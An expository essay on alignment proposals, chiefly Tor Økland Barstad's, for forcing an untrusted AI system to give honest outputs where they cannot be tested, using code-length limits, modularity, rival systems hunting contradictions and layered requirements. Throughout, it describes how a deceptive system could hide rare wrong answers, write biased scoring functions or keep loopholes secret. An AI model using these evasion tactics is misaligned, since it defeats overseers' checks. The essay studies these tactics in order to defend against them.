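# Can programs that meet their requirements be forced to give honest outputs where they cannot be tested?

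## What can be tested and what cannot

A computer program that passes every available test may still give wrong answers on inputs that nobody tested. This problem is familiar from ordinary software, but it is harder to deal with in advanced artificial intelligence, because nobody can safely or reliably check many of the outputs people most want from such systems, such as designs for new machines or judgements about whether another AI system is safe. One response is to require more than right answers on tests. For example, people could require that a program's code be short, that it come with a proof, or that the requirements themselves meet further requirements. The question is whether such requirements can ensure that only honest programs pass, so that people could rely on the outputs they cannot check.

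### Where the question comes from

The question in this form goes back to Tor Økland Barstad, who writes on the forum LessWrong about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Barstad's *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* appeared in June 2022, and a second post followed on 9 July. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.) The first post is a dialogue with an imaginary friend about a superintelligent system that may only be pretending to help. Barstad argues that if someone asked such a system for the source code of a safe successor, the reply would look convincing whether or not it was really helping. Pretending is much harder with some other requests, such as a request to prove a mathematical conjecture. In the series, Barstad looks for ways to build up from requests that are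 hard to fake to the requests that matter most. Barstad describes the series in *AGI-assisted Alignment* as partly a contingency plan in case superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved alignment.

Barstad divided tasks into testable and untestable ones in a comment the following year. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) had argued that the language model GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He concluded that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, should consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to Barnett, and Barstad asked Bensinger why MIRI had written so much about examples like an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron, and so little about ways of getting reliable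 answers out of a machine. Bensinger answered in part that if AI does rescue the world, it will probably do so through some concrete action such as building nanotechnology, not by helping with alignment. Barstad thought this was where they disagreed, and described a process in which people get many rounds of help from machines, all inside the computer, before acting on any machine's plan. This process depends on knowing which kinds of help people can check.

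### Inside and outside the testable range

Barstad's comment uses the word "test-range" for tasks where people can safely and reliably test whether an output meets their requirements. A plainer name is the "testable range", meaning all the inputs on which people can test a program's outputs in this way. "Safely" here means that people can be exposed to the outputs without danger. Barstad sets aside the separate danger of running a powerful system at all, since the system might exploit a security flaw in its computer even while playing tic-tac-toe.

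Whether a program produces prime numbers can easily be tested. However a program arrived at 97, a second, very simple program can confirm that it is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and finding a remainder each time, since every composite number below 121 has one of those four as a factor. Predictions of how people will answer questions that other people wrote can also be tested, because researchers can put the questions to people and compare the answers with the predictions. They could not check every prediction this way, but they could check a random sample, and Barstad suggests having rival AI systems point out the predictions that look badly calibrated.

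Chess moves are harder to check. Most people cannot tell by looking whether a strong program's move is good, but they can have programs play each other and count the wins. This is safe and takes few resources, so Barstad's comment counts good chess moves as testable. A match measures a program's play as a whole, though. A program built to blunder in one rare position could keep winning matches for years, so the check on any single move is much weaker than the check on whether a number is prime.

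Now suppose a program must predict how people would react to a persuasive essay written by a very capable machine. Recording their reactions would be no harder than before, but showing them the essay could itself do harm if it is good enough at changing what they believe or do. Barstad mentions less dangerous versions of the experiment, in which the readers are temporarily isolated from the rest of the world and none of them operates the AI system, but still leaves the general task outside the range of what can be tested. So the same kind of prediction can be testable or untestable depending on who wrote the text.

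Barstad's other example from outside the range is a plan for machines that would copy a strawberry at the molecular level. Anyone judging the plan by reading it would have to follow chemistry and engineering that no human has worked out. Testing it would mean building the machines, and *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm* calls it "quite risky" to follow a superintelligent system's instructions for advanced nanotechnology. Even a finished strawberry would not show that the plan met its requirements, because the plan must also respect the spirit of the request, which presumably excludes plans that produce the strawberry but poison the laboratory.

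The strawberry plan runs together three obstacles that are worth separating, since different things remove them.

Some outputs are too hard to check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computer code that an engineer can safely review, but whose failures are too subtle for the engineer to notice. This can happen even when the person has the relevant data. In another of the paper's examples, a drone streams its laser measurements to a person who cannot interpret them, while the drone's own system can use them to estimate the shapes and distances of objects. More time, better tools or a capable assistant might make such outputs possible to check.

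Other outputs, such as the persuasive essay, are too dangerous to check. More precise instruments would not help, because the danger comes from being exposed to the output. Isolation might help, or an indirect check that keeps people away from the output.

Other claims cannot be checked yet. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers could not check this directly until September 1846, when Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. A forecast about the year 2040 is also not yet checkable, and some people may have to act on it before then.

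### Why passing tests settles so little

Passing the tests does not by itself guarantee that a program behaves well on untested inputs. Suppose people want a program that takes the side *s* of a square and returns the area, but they can test it only on whole-number sides from 1 to 100. In reality anyone can check larger squares, so we can see what the tests missed. Three candidate programs illustrate the problem.

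- Program A returns *s* × *s*.
- Program B returns *s* × *s* when *s* is at most 100, and 0 for anything larger.
- Program C returns *s* × *s* + *c*(*s* − 1)(*s* − 2)…(*s* − 100), where *c* is a fixed number other than 0.

All three programs pass all hundred tests. In program C, at every tested side, one of the hundred brackets equals zero, so the whole product is zero. At *s* = 101 the brackets are 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 1, and they multiply to 100!, a number with 158 digits. Program C therefore returns 10,201 + *c* × 100!, where the right answer is 10,201. Its author can make this output any number by choosing *c*, so the hundred correct answers put no limit on the output at 101. For example, *c* = (7 − 10,201)/100! gives 7. Program C is also wrong at a side of 2.5, between two tests that it passed, because none of the brackets is zero there. Someone who read program B's code would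 at least notice the special case at 100, but program C uses a single formula for every side.

If the number of possible inputs is finite, we can count the functions that pass. Suppose a function answers yes or no for each of the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, and tests check its answers for 1,000 of them. Each of the other 24 answers can be yes or no, so 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 different functions pass every test. Only one of these is right on every input, and only 301 are right on at least 22 of the 24 untested inputs. For any one untested input, half of the passing functions give yes and half give no, so a person with no reason to prefer one passing function to another would learn nothing about that input from the thousand successful tests. Even this example is generous, because the tests cover nearly 98 percent of the inputs. With eleven binary digits and the same number of tests, the number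 of passing functions has 316 digits.

People nevertheless rely on tests all the time, often with good reason. They usually make an unstated assumption that connects the tested inputs to the rest. The best understood assumption is random sampling. If someone fixes the function first and then draws the 1,000 test inputs at random, a function with a single wrong answer passes every test only if its bad input is among the 24 left out, which has a probability of 24/1,024, or about 2.3 percent. With two wrong answers, the probability falls to about 0.05 percent, so passing every test is strong evidence under this assumption.

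The assumption fails here because the testable inputs are not a random sample. Inputs are untestable because they are hard, dangerous or out of reach, and those same features might lead a program to behave differently on them.

Researchers can rehearse the problem within the testable range. In each trial, they score programs on one part of it, called the scored range, and then test the winning programs on the rest. For the squares, the scored range might be sides 1 to 100, with 101 to 200 held back, and programs B and C would fail at side 101. This improves on scoring alone, but people can check the held-back inputs, so a program that succeeds on them still may not do as well on inputs people cannot check.

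Tests are also just one kind of requirement. A requirement is any condition that a program must meet before people accept it, and it can concern the program's outputs, its code, the time or memory it uses, or a proof about it. For example, a tight limit on the length of the code might exclude program B without anyone testing a side above 100. Program search is any process that looks for programs that score well on stated requirements. Training a neural network is a familiar example, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings in small steps, each in a direction that should improve the score. If a search finds a program that meets the requirements, but sixteen million others would have met them equally well, which one it finds depends on how the search works and on any further requirements people added.

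### Honest and truthful answers

The hope is to end up with honest programs, and an honest program can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues define the two notions exactly. For a question about some quantity *Y*, the answer *y* is truthful if *Y* really does equal *y*. The answer is honest if *y* is the value that the answering system itself takes to be most probable. Writing Pr for the system's own probabilities and *o* for what it has observed, honesty requires that

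Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every possible value *y′*.

Their running example is a system that answers questions about the weather from the reports of a station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If the system has no information about the jam and reports a calm day during a gale, it is honest but mistaken. If it has learned of the jam and its other readings make wind more likely, reporting "no wind" is dishonest, even if the day happens to be calm. The definition requires only a best guess, so an honest answer can be one that the system rates as more likely false than true. For example, if the system gives rain a probability of 40 percent, sun 35 percent and snow 25 percent, the honest answer is rain.

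Where people can score a system's outputs at all, they can score whether those outputs are true. They cannot score honesty in the same way, because they cannot directly see the system's probabilities, and some systems may not have beliefs in any form that people could interpret. Truth and honesty do not always go together, but Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information to guess correctly is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a sensible way to get honest ones.

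Their example of the engineer reviewing code shows how it can go wrong. A system learns from code that the engineer has labelled correct or incorrect, and every label is right. Two policies fit the labels perfectly. One gives the correct label, and the other gives whatever label the engineer would give. They differ only on code whose flaws the engineer would miss. This is the same problem as with programs A and C, except that nobody can check the code on which the policies differ, as one could check side 101.

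Any argument for trusting a program where its outputs cannot be tested needs a premise that the tests do not supply, and people disagree about which premise can be justified. Barstad hopes that well-chosen requirements can make dishonesty require something measurable, such as extra code. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect, which suggests that the premise has to come from somewhere other than behaviour. Some researchers would ask for a proof with every output, but they would then have to trust that the statement proved is the one people care about. Others would use AI assistance to help humans check more questions, which works only as far as the assistance is sound. Others would train a system purely to predict and base their trust on what that training rewards.

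## The view that well-chosen requirements can force honest outputs

Barstad looks for the missing premise in the extra material a program needs in order to cheat. A program that gives right answers wherever people can check them, and wrong answers somewhere else, must contain something that distinguishes the two cases. If people reward programs for having as little of that material as possible, a program without it should score higher. Barstad argues for this conceptual proposal with toy examples and describes the list of techniques as far from complete.

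### Asking for a program instead of an answer

Suppose people want good chess moves from a powerful AI system that they do not trust. Barstad suggests asking it for a program that searches for good moves. The system must then supply one method for every position, without knowing which positions will come up or what people will do with the answers. If people instead asked for a move and an explanation in each position, a system built to mislead them could tailor each reply to the situation. People can test such a program in the matches described earlier, and could also check that it wins while using less computation than its opponents.

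A program that only plays chess may also be easier to follow than the moves themselves, if its author wrote it to be read. Barstad expects a superintelligent system to be able to write very clear code, so obscure code would be a reason for suspicion. Barstad would also find it suspicious if the system could not prove that the program works, and more so the narrower the program is.

Barstad thinks people should request what he calls a "specialised transparent verifiable program". "Specialised" means that the program handles a limited range of questions, and that any reasoning it needs is narrow and closed off from its other parts. "Transparent" means that the program is no harder for people to understand than the task requires. It could include a neural network, whose workings people cannot easily read, but only with tight limits on what the network does and how it affects the rest of the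 program. "Verifiable" is a matter of degree. In the best case, a proof shows that the whole program does what it should. Otherwise, people may have proofs about some of its parts, or tests against data that the AI system did not have when it wrote the program.

People might trust such programs more than the system that wrote them. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* therefore proposes using them to widen the range of programs that people can verify. For example, a verified program that finds bugs could help people check the next program. Barstad would also accept some imperfect tools. People might still use a program they are only 90 percent confident in where it can help and has little opportunity to do damage.

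Much of what people want from AI is less tidy than chess. Barstad admits to having no watertight argument that specialised programs can go far beyond tidy domains, but is somewhat optimistic. The "expert systems" that earlier AI researchers wrote, which were programs made of explicit rules, coped badly with the complexity of the real world. Barstad thinks they are a poor guide to what specialised programs can do, because a superintelligent system could write far more rules, and far subtler ones, than unaided people could.

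Asking for a program also does not by itself prevent deception. An untrusted system could write a program that passes every check and still misbehaves on rare inputs, perhaps with no single line that a reader could identify as the cause. Barstad leaves open whether anyone can rule this out. The techniques below are meant to make such deception harder.

### What it means to force an output

It is easy to write a chess program that plays bad moves, but much harder to write one that plays bad moves and still wins the matches used to select programs. Barstad means "hard" in this second sense. A requirement can force honest outputs even though anyone could write a dishonest program, as long as the search does not select dishonest programs.

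Suppose every candidate program has a score that combines its accuracy on the scored range with other things, such as the length of its code. Let *H* be the highest score that any honest program can get, and *D* the highest score of any program that is dishonest on at least one input. The search will certainly end with an honest program if *H* is greater than *D* and the search finds a program that scores above *D*. People can influence the gap between *H* and *D* through the requirements they choose, but finding a program that scores above *D* depends on the search.

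Most of Barstad's techniques are meant to lower *D* for the kind of program that finds right answers in general but replaces some of them on chosen inputs.

### Making exceptions expensive

The most basic technique is to give points for short source code. In the example of the squares, a special case for large sides took extra code. Similarly, a chess program built to blunder in one rare position needs code to recognise that position. The usual notation for a chess position takes several dozen characters, and even a more compact test takes a few. A rival program without the test could win just as many matches and score higher for brevity. People could count the length of each function separately, or supply a library of functions that programs can call without adding to their length. With the library, programs would not lose points for using standard tools, and the count would mainly measure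 the code specific to each program.

Brevity is partly a stand-in for generality, which Barstad would also like to measure directly. If a pocket calculator had special circuitry for 237 + 418, we would wonder why. To find similar special cases in a program, people could remove or simplify small pieces of its code and record which outputs change. A piece that affects only a tiny share of inputs deserves a closer look. People could also search for a rewritten version of the program that is no longer than the original and does just as well on the testable range, but gives different answers outside it. If such a version exists, the requirements do not determine those answers, and Barstad would trust both the program and its author less.

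Requirements can also limit computation. A program that only looks for the right answer can stop when it finds it. A program that deceives selectively may also have to work out whether anyone will check and which wrong answer people would believe, so it takes longer. It could avoid most of this work by storing a list of inputs on which to give wrong answers, but the list would make its code longer. Limiting both length and computation therefore works better than limiting only one.

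Another approach is to write modular code, in which parts of the program lack the information they would need to behave differently where they cannot be tested. For example, a program that judges whether bridge designs are safe might have a part that solves systems of equations. This part receives a table of numbers and returns another. If nothing in the numbers shows whether they come from a test case or from a bridge that people are about to build, the part cannot treat the two differently. Barstad proposes measuring how much of a program consists of such parts. Other AI systems would see the inputs to each part and try to guess whether they came from inside or outside the testable range, and the program would score well if their guesses were no better than chance. Some part of the program must still combine the others, and that part may have enough information to distinguish cases that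 can be tested from those that cannot.

People could also reward programs for sharing code with other programs whose outputs they can check completely. Barstad's examples are theorem provers, game players and programs that predict what people say next in existing recordings. In Barstad's comparison, it is harder to make a car fail in very specific conditions if it must use the same parts as other vehicles that people have tested thoroughly, because a flaw in a shared part would tend to show up in those vehicles too. Barstad would accept longer or slower programs in return for more shared code, so the techniques can conflict. Scores could combine them in a weighted sum or a more elaborate way.

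It also helps if no single author writes the whole program. In Barstad's comparison with cars, someone who wants the steering wheel to fail only in certain conditions will find this harder if somebody else makes it. In software, one system could write a description of each part, and other systems could write the code from the descriptions. As a further check, a chain of separate systems could turn the code back into a description, the new description into code, and so on. If the program's behaviour drifts after several rounds, the original description left something important open, or one of the systems changed it.

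Several systems could also write the whole program independently, using different designs. People would run the versions side by side and treat disagreement as a warning. To mislead people, the versions would have to fail on the same inputs in the same way, which should be difficult if the systems cannot coordinate. Barstad would also vary the conditions, for example by giving some systems plenty of background knowledge and others as little as possible. Experiments can measure how often independently written programs make the same mistakes, and a later section discusses this.

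Finally, people can restrict the language in which systems write programs. Barstad calls the tool for this a "function-builder". Some function-builders would let a system combine ready-made snippets of code according to fixed rules. A stricter one would let it choose only a few numbers in a function that people have otherwise written themselves. For example, suppose the only programs allowed are formulas of the form *a* × *x* + *b*. A system cannot write exceptions in this language, and exact test results for two different values of *x* determine both *a* and *b*, so every program that passes gives the same answer for every *x*. However, the language must be able to express the right answer. If the true relationship is a curve, a program that passes both tests will be wrong almost everywhere else.

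### Looking for contradictions

Each of these techniques is plausible, but people would need to know whether a particular set of requirements had worked. They cannot check the outputs they care about most, but they can often find out whether two programs that meet the requirements differ on those outputs.

A requirement has what Barstad calls "wiggle room" if it accepts two outputs that contradict each other. Two programs contradict each other if their answers do so on at least one input. Answers can differ without contradicting each other. Two chess programs can recommend different moves in the same position and both be right, but if one reports that White can force a win and the other that Black can, at least one is wrong.

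This idea is useful because nobody has to know which answer is right. For example, one accepted program might predict that the persuasive essay that is too dangerous to show to readers would change the minds of 70 percent of them, while another predicts 20 percent. By comparing the two predictions, people can learn that their requirements accept at least one bad prediction without anyone reading the essay.

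Barstad illustrates wiggle room with a requirement for arguments about prime numbers. To argue that 97 is not prime, a system must submit a list of integers whose product is 97. This is meant to be impossible because 97 is prime, but the list 1, 97 meets the requirement. Suppose another system must argue that 97 is prime, and does so with the four divisions described earlier. People then have two accepted arguments with opposite conclusions, so they know one of the requirements is faulty, even if they do not yet see which. They can repair the first requirement by demanding at least two integers, all greater than 1. The list 7, 13 still shows that 91 is not prime, but no list will pass for 97.

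To find such faults in harder cases, Barstad would have AI systems compete for points. If one system claims to have the shortest program for some task, a rival scores by producing a shorter one. If one claims that every output of a program meets a certain standard, a rival scores by naming an input for which the output fails it. Systems can also bet on a program's predictions, and rivals can bet against the ones they think are wrong. The most important way to earn points is to produce two programs that meet all the requirements but contradict each other.

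The rules are meant to get a deceptive system to use its skills to expose deception. A system that can write an accepted program with a hidden exception can often write one without it too. Submitting both programs together earns points, while withholding the pair earns nothing and leaves the points for a rival. The systems best able to exploit a loophole would therefore gain the most by revealing it, at least if they pursue points.

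Contradictions only count if both programs are acceptable, so the minimum acceptable score matters. Barstad gives the example of requiring at least 80 percent of the highest possible score. Suppose the best honest program gets 1,000 points and the same program with one exception added gets 990. Both pass at 80 percent, and the competition will expose the contradiction. To exclude the dishonest program, people would have to raise the minimum above 99 percent. One exception adds very little to a long program, so in practice they might have to accept only programs extremely close to the best possible score.

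### The bowl that leaks on Sundays

A comparison with bowls explains why Barstad thinks wiggle room is so informative. A bowl that leaks only on Sunday afternoons is presumably harder to make than one that never leaks. The important comparison is between how hard each is to make under the requirements.

If the ordinary bowl is easier to make than the one that leaks on Sundays, a contest that rewards simplicity selects ordinary bowls. If the two are equally easy, both kinds win, and their makers can earn points by demonstrating how the bowls differ. People would be misled without warning only if the leaking bowl were easier to make, because every winning bowl would then leak on Sundays and no contradiction between winners would reveal it. So a set of requirements can fail unnoticed only if the dishonest programs that meet them do better than honest ones and agree with one another.

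A requirement that leaves no wiggle room can still force wrong outputs, particularly when a program is wrong for some reason other than a deliberate exception. Suppose people want a short program that recognises leap years, and they can test it only on the years from 1901 to 2099. The rule "divisible by four" passes every test but is wrong about 2100, because years that end a century are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The right program is longer, so rewarding brevity selects the wrong one. Barstad acknowledges that minimising code can force errors of this kind. The absence of wiggle room is necessary for trusting a requirement, but it is not sufficient.

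Barstad therefore asks how likely a requirement is to force good outputs, given that it has little or no wiggle room. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before any competition, people think there is a 30 percent chance that their requirements force right answers, a 10 percent chance that they force particular wrong answers, and a 60 percent chance that they leave wiggle room. If a perfect search then finds no contradiction, wiggle room is ruled out, and the chance that the requirements force right answers rises to 30/(30 + 10), or 75 percent.

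Now suppose people add restrictions that lower the chance of forced wrong answers from 10 percent to 1 percent and raise the chance of wiggle room to 69 percent. The chance that the requirements force right answers is still 30 percent. But if the same perfect search finds no contradiction, that chance rises to 30/31, or about 97 percent. In Barstad's view, then, people could start out quite unsure whether a requirement works and still have good reason to trust it after seeing the result of the competition. They would need good grounds for the 1 percent, however, and the competition does not provide them. They might get some by trying the same requirements on tasks where they can check everything.

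### What the view assumes

One of the main assumptions Barstad states is that the search finds systems that act to maximise their score on every request. Without this, the competition for contradictions could fail in the cases that matter most. A system that cared about later requests might accept a loss now to keep a loophole secret, and its rivals might do the same. When Barstad's imaginary friend asks how to ensure that a system always makes an earnest attempt, Barstad jokingly leaves the problem as an exercise for the reader. Barstad is a little more specific in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, an unfinished draft whose title refers to two other proposals for evaluating AI reasoning. The draft describes such systems as trivial to obtain with unlimited ability to search for them, but leaves open how hard this would be in reality, against a deadline. A search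 can also get stuck at a system that scores well but not as well as possible, and such a system might lack the skill to find some contradictions.

People must also know that the search is good, because a poor search may find no contradiction even when one exists. In the second calculation above, suppose the search misses half of the contradictions that exist. The chance that the requirements force right answers is then 30/(30 + 1 + 34.5), or about 46 percent, compared with 97 percent for a perfect search. People could test the search by planting loopholes and counting how many the systems find. They would learn how well the search finds loopholes that people can invent, but perhaps little about how well it finds ones that only a much more capable system would think of.

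The draft adds some practical conditions for a technique built on these ideas, in which AI systems write long arguments and other programs score them. The AI systems should have roughly human ability or better, which Barstad did not think existing systems had. People must also contain the systems securely, and it is better to start too early than too late. Barstad thinks the approach has a good chance of solving the alignment problem "in theory, but not necessarily in practice", because time and computing power will be limited and containing such systems is partly a problem of organisation. Barstad also compares the techniques to the routine tests that programmers write for critical software, which would be unwise to skip even though they do not guarantee that the software works.

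The remaining assumption is that there is some reasonably general way of computing the right answers. Otherwise, a program needs no extra code to give a false one. Multiplication has a general rule, so a program that is wrong about one product needs additional code. Telephone numbers follow no such rule, so a program that returns them must store every entry separately, and a false entry takes up as much space as a true one. Rewards for brevity, generality or shared code therefore don't favor true entries over false ones. Many questions that people would like to ask, such as how readers would react to a persuasive essay, presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

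## Requirements on requirements

A requirement without wiggle room can still settle the answers wrongly, as the short rule for leap years did. That rule was wrong by accident, but a requirement can also be wrong by design. Suppose an AI system proposes that people accept a report on a bridge only if it declares the bridge safe. This requirement has no wiggle room, because all accepted reports on a bridge will agree that it is safe, even if it is about to collapse.

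People therefore need a reason to think that a requirement without wiggle room forces right answers rather than particular wrong ones. Barstad looks for one by testing the requirement itself. People describe a family of requirements that all look good to them, then check whether programs that meet different requirements in the family contradict each other.

### The ladder

A requirement can itself be a small program that takes a candidate program as input and returns "accept" or "reject", or a score. Another program can judge the requirement in the same way, and a further program can judge that one. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* gives an example with four levels above the functions that produce the answers. Level-1 requirements decide which of those functions to accept, level-2 requirements decide which level-1 requirements to accept, and level-3 requirements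 do the same for level 2. At level 4, a human-written scoring function grades the level-3 requirements. AI systems can propose everything below level 4. Each level can set many conditions for the one beneath it, typically including low wiggle room.

For bridges, a first-level requirement might be that a program agrees with the results of a thousand load tests and has at most 500 lines. A second-level requirement might be that any first-level requirement must use the load tests, limit the length of the code and not mention any particular bridge.

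The extra level is useful because people are often unsure how strict to be. They may believe that a length limit helps but not know whether to set it at 200 lines or 2,000. At the second level, they can allow every limit in between and see whether the answers depend on the choice.

AI systems may also know better than people which checks work. Barstad compares this to magicians who write the rules for other magicians' performances. A good magician can fool most audiences, but would also know which rules make that harder, such as banning cards, allowing only one hand and filming everything in slow motion from several angles. Barstad wants the upper levels to reward AI systems for writing such rules.

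### Second-level wiggle room

Let *U* be a second-level requirement. Take every requirement that *U* accepts, and pool all the programs that at least one of them accepts. *U* has second-level wiggle room if the pool contains two programs that contradict each other. In other words, there are requirements *R* and *R′*, programs *p* and *q*, and an input *x* such that

*U* accepts *R* and *R′*, *R* accepts *p*, *R′* accepts *q*, and *p*(*x*) contradicts *q*(*x*).

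*R* and *R′* can be the same requirement, so ordinary wiggle room in any accepted requirement counts too. If *U* accepts only requirements with no wiggle room of their own, any contradiction in the pool must be between programs that meet different requirements.

The squares are a simple example, if we again pretend that nobody can check a side above 100. Requirement A accepts only programs that return *s* × *s* for every side, and requirement B accepts only programs that return *s* × *s* up to 100 and 0 beyond. Neither requirement has wiggle room, because all the programs that meet it agree with each other. An upper level that admits both requirements does have wiggle room, because the pool contains two different answers for a side of 101. People who had only requirement B would see no warning, but people who look at the whole pool learn that their upper level is too loose, even if they cannot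 tell which answer is right.

They might respond by limiting the length of the formula that defines a requirement's acceptable outputs. The table gives the formulas in the programming language Python, where `*` multiplies and `%` gives the remainder after division.

| Requirement | Outputs must match | Characters | At side 100 | At side 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `s*s` | 3 | 10,000 | 10,201 |
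| B | `s*s if s<=100 else 0` | 20 | 10,000 | 0 |
| D | `s*s%10001` | 9 | 10,000 | 200 |

A limit of ten characters excludes requirement B, but a competitor looking for contradictions could then submit requirement D. Its formula divides the square by 10,001 and keeps the remainder. For sides up to 100, the square is smaller than 10,001, so the remainder equals the square and the formula passes all hundred tests. The contradiction between A and D shows that ten characters is still too many. With a limit of three, only `s*s` passes the tests.

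People could also get rid of second-level wiggle room by admitting a single requirement, but then they would learn nothing new. The absence of contradictions means more if the upper level admits many different requirements. Barstad would therefore admit requirements that are strict in different ways. For example, some might limit code length very tightly, while others allow longer code but restrict how the program's parts share information. If all of them lead to the same answers, more than one thing is probably keeping bad programs out. Barstad also expects that if people have chosen well, the accepted answers should converge as they add more restrictions that they believe in.

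### Judging arguments that are too long to read

Barstad mainly wants the ladder for judging arguments that no person could read in full. For example, an AI system that had designed a safe successor would submit a long argument that the design does what people asked for. The argument would be a network of assumptions and small steps. Each step goes from stated assumptions to a conclusion, which later steps can use as an assumption. The argument is modelled on a rigorous mathematical proof, although it could be about how code or a machine behaves. A reviewer should be able to judge one step in a single sitting, preferably in about 3 to 30 minutes, without studying the whole argument.

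In most cases nobody would review the steps. Separate programs would predict how particular people would answer questions about each one, such as whether the conclusion follows, how confident they are, and whether a term is ambiguous. This mostly keeps people from reading text that a superintelligent system wrote, though they may have to read a sample to test the predictions. The proposal resembles debate (discussed in a later section), in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, but it replaces the judge with a scoring function.

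The scoring function turns the predictions into a score for the whole network. Barstad suggests that the score could estimate how likely the conclusion is to hold even if some of the steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of 100 steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right. The chance that the whole chain is right is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With three such chains to the same conclusion, the chance that at least one is right rises to about 75 percent, if their errors are independent.

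Predicted agreement is a poor guide by itself, because a skilful system might lead people to any conclusion in small enough steps. In Barstad's draft, AI systems therefore argue both for a claim and for its negation. If both arguments get high scores, the scoring function has wiggle room, and people can tighten it and try again. They might count only steps about which reviewers would feel very confident, or give more weight to reviewers who are hard to convince of contradictory claims. They might also look for small rises in disagreement among those reviewers. A step that 1 percent of them reject deserves suspicion if most other steps are rejected by fewer than 0.1 percent. Even before the wiggle room disappears, people can check whether a change helps, for example by counting the steps a system needs to reach a contradiction.

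A scoring function that rejects every argument has no wiggle room, but is useless. Barstad therefore also measures "reach", the range of questions on which some argument for an answer can get a high score. Reach and low wiggle room can conflict. If a scoring function allows only precisely defined terms, it may prevent contradictions in mathematics and computing but rule out arguments about most other subjects. Barstad suggests limiting vague terms to a few short steps of an argument.

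### Consistency for the wrong reasons

People may not know how to write a good scoring function, so Barstad would have AI systems propose them. A dishonest system could then propose a function that gives high scores only to arguments for the conclusions it prefers. Barstad explained how to prevent this in the comments under a post by John Wentworth (2023), *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* Wentworth is an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong as johnswentworth. Barstad's explanation uses four properties that a scoring function might have:

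- **Low wiggle room:** no two arguments with contradictory conclusions both get high scores.
- **Reliance on good judgement:** the function uses regularities in when people judge well to separate their good judgements from their bad ones, and lets no bad ones through.
- **Hidden intelligence:** the function itself reasons its way towards particular conclusions.
- **Hard-coded bias:** the author has written a preference for particular conclusions into the function.

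Barstad assumes two implications between them:

reliance on good judgement ⇒ low wiggle room

low wiggle room ⇒ reliance on good judgement, or hidden intelligence, or hard-coded bias

The upper implication holds because correct steps from true assumptions lead only to true conclusions, which cannot contradict each other. The converse does not hold, since a biased function can be just as consistent. But if people can rule out hidden intelligence and hard-coded bias, the lower implication leaves only reliance on good judgement. Low wiggle room, which AI systems can search for, would then be a sign of this reliance, which people cannot observe directly.

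Tight limits on code and computation are the main defence against hidden intelligence, because a very short function has no room for a reasoner. They also leave little room for a list of favoured conclusions. The function still needs information about human judgement, so it may call the separate programs that predict reviewers' answers, and their code does not count towards its length. This is meant to let the function rely on good judgement with little code of its own, while a bias would still take a lot of code to encode.

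However, the choice of questions for the predicted reviewers could reintroduce bias. Barstad gives the example of a system that tries to convince people that P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Its scoring function could include a question about whether each step concludes that P ≠ NP, and subtract points if reviewers would say yes. To prevent this, people could supply a fixed list of permitted questions. They could also allow new questions proposed by systems, but only if reviewers would probably find them no more suspicious than those on the list.

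Limiting the number of questions should help too. Suppose a function may use at most 40 questions, and needs 40 general ones to prevent contradictions. Replacing one of them with a question aimed at a single conclusion would cause contradictions elsewhere. Barstad thinks functions that must avoid contradictions within such a limit will have to use general questions about good argument.

Finally, people can hide an argument's subject from the function. They could write an outline of the function, let AI systems fill in only some of its parts, and give each of those parts as little information as possible. For instance, the part that combines the steps' scores does not need the steps' content. Other AI systems would try to guess from each part's inputs which conclusion the argument supports, and the function would pass only if they could not guess reliably.

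These restrictions make some kinds of bias harder to include, but the lower implication is still an unproven assumption. A function could also be consistent because people are consistently wrong. If even the most careful reviewers share a mistaken belief about some subject, a short function with no bias of its own could give a high score to the argument that agrees with them and a low score to the correct one. Barstad points out that claims are closely connected, so a false belief will often lead to a contradiction somewhere else. For example, running a piece of code can expose a false belief about what it returns. This is less reassuring for mistaken beliefs that have few consequences within the testable range.

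### Trials with held-back inputs

Barstad also wants to gather evidence about which requirements force right answers, using tasks where people can check everything. As in the rehearsal described earlier, AI systems compete on the scored range under some set of requirements, and people then check the programs' answers on the held-back inputs. The competition did not reward right answers on those inputs, so a program that gives them must do so because of the requirements or because of how these systems tend to write programs.

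People can build a record for each set of requirements over many trials. As an invented example, suppose that rewarding short code left only one possible set of held-back answers in 120 of 200 trials, and those answers were right in 90 of the 120, or 75 percent. In another 200 trials, rewarding both short code and code shared with other programs left only one possible set in 80, and those answers were right in 79 of the 80, or nearly 99 percent. The combination settles the answers less often, but people have better reason to trust it when it does.

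Running all these trials would take a lot of computing power, so Barstad would run only some of them and let AI systems bet on the results. The systems could also propose general rules for predicting which requirements to trust. A rule would earn points for being simple and for rarely endorsing a requirement that forces wrong answers, and rival systems would look for cases where it fails. People could then apply the best rules to questions outside the testable range and see whether the rules agree.

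The record is easy to interpret within the testable range. If a set of requirements had a 1 percent chance of failing in each trial, 300 independent trials would all succeed only about 5 percent of the time. So 300 straight successes would be good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, at least on similar tasks. But questions that nobody can check may not be similar. In a review under Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, asked how people could know that an AI system's training carries over reliably to alignment research when they lack the expertise to test its work there.

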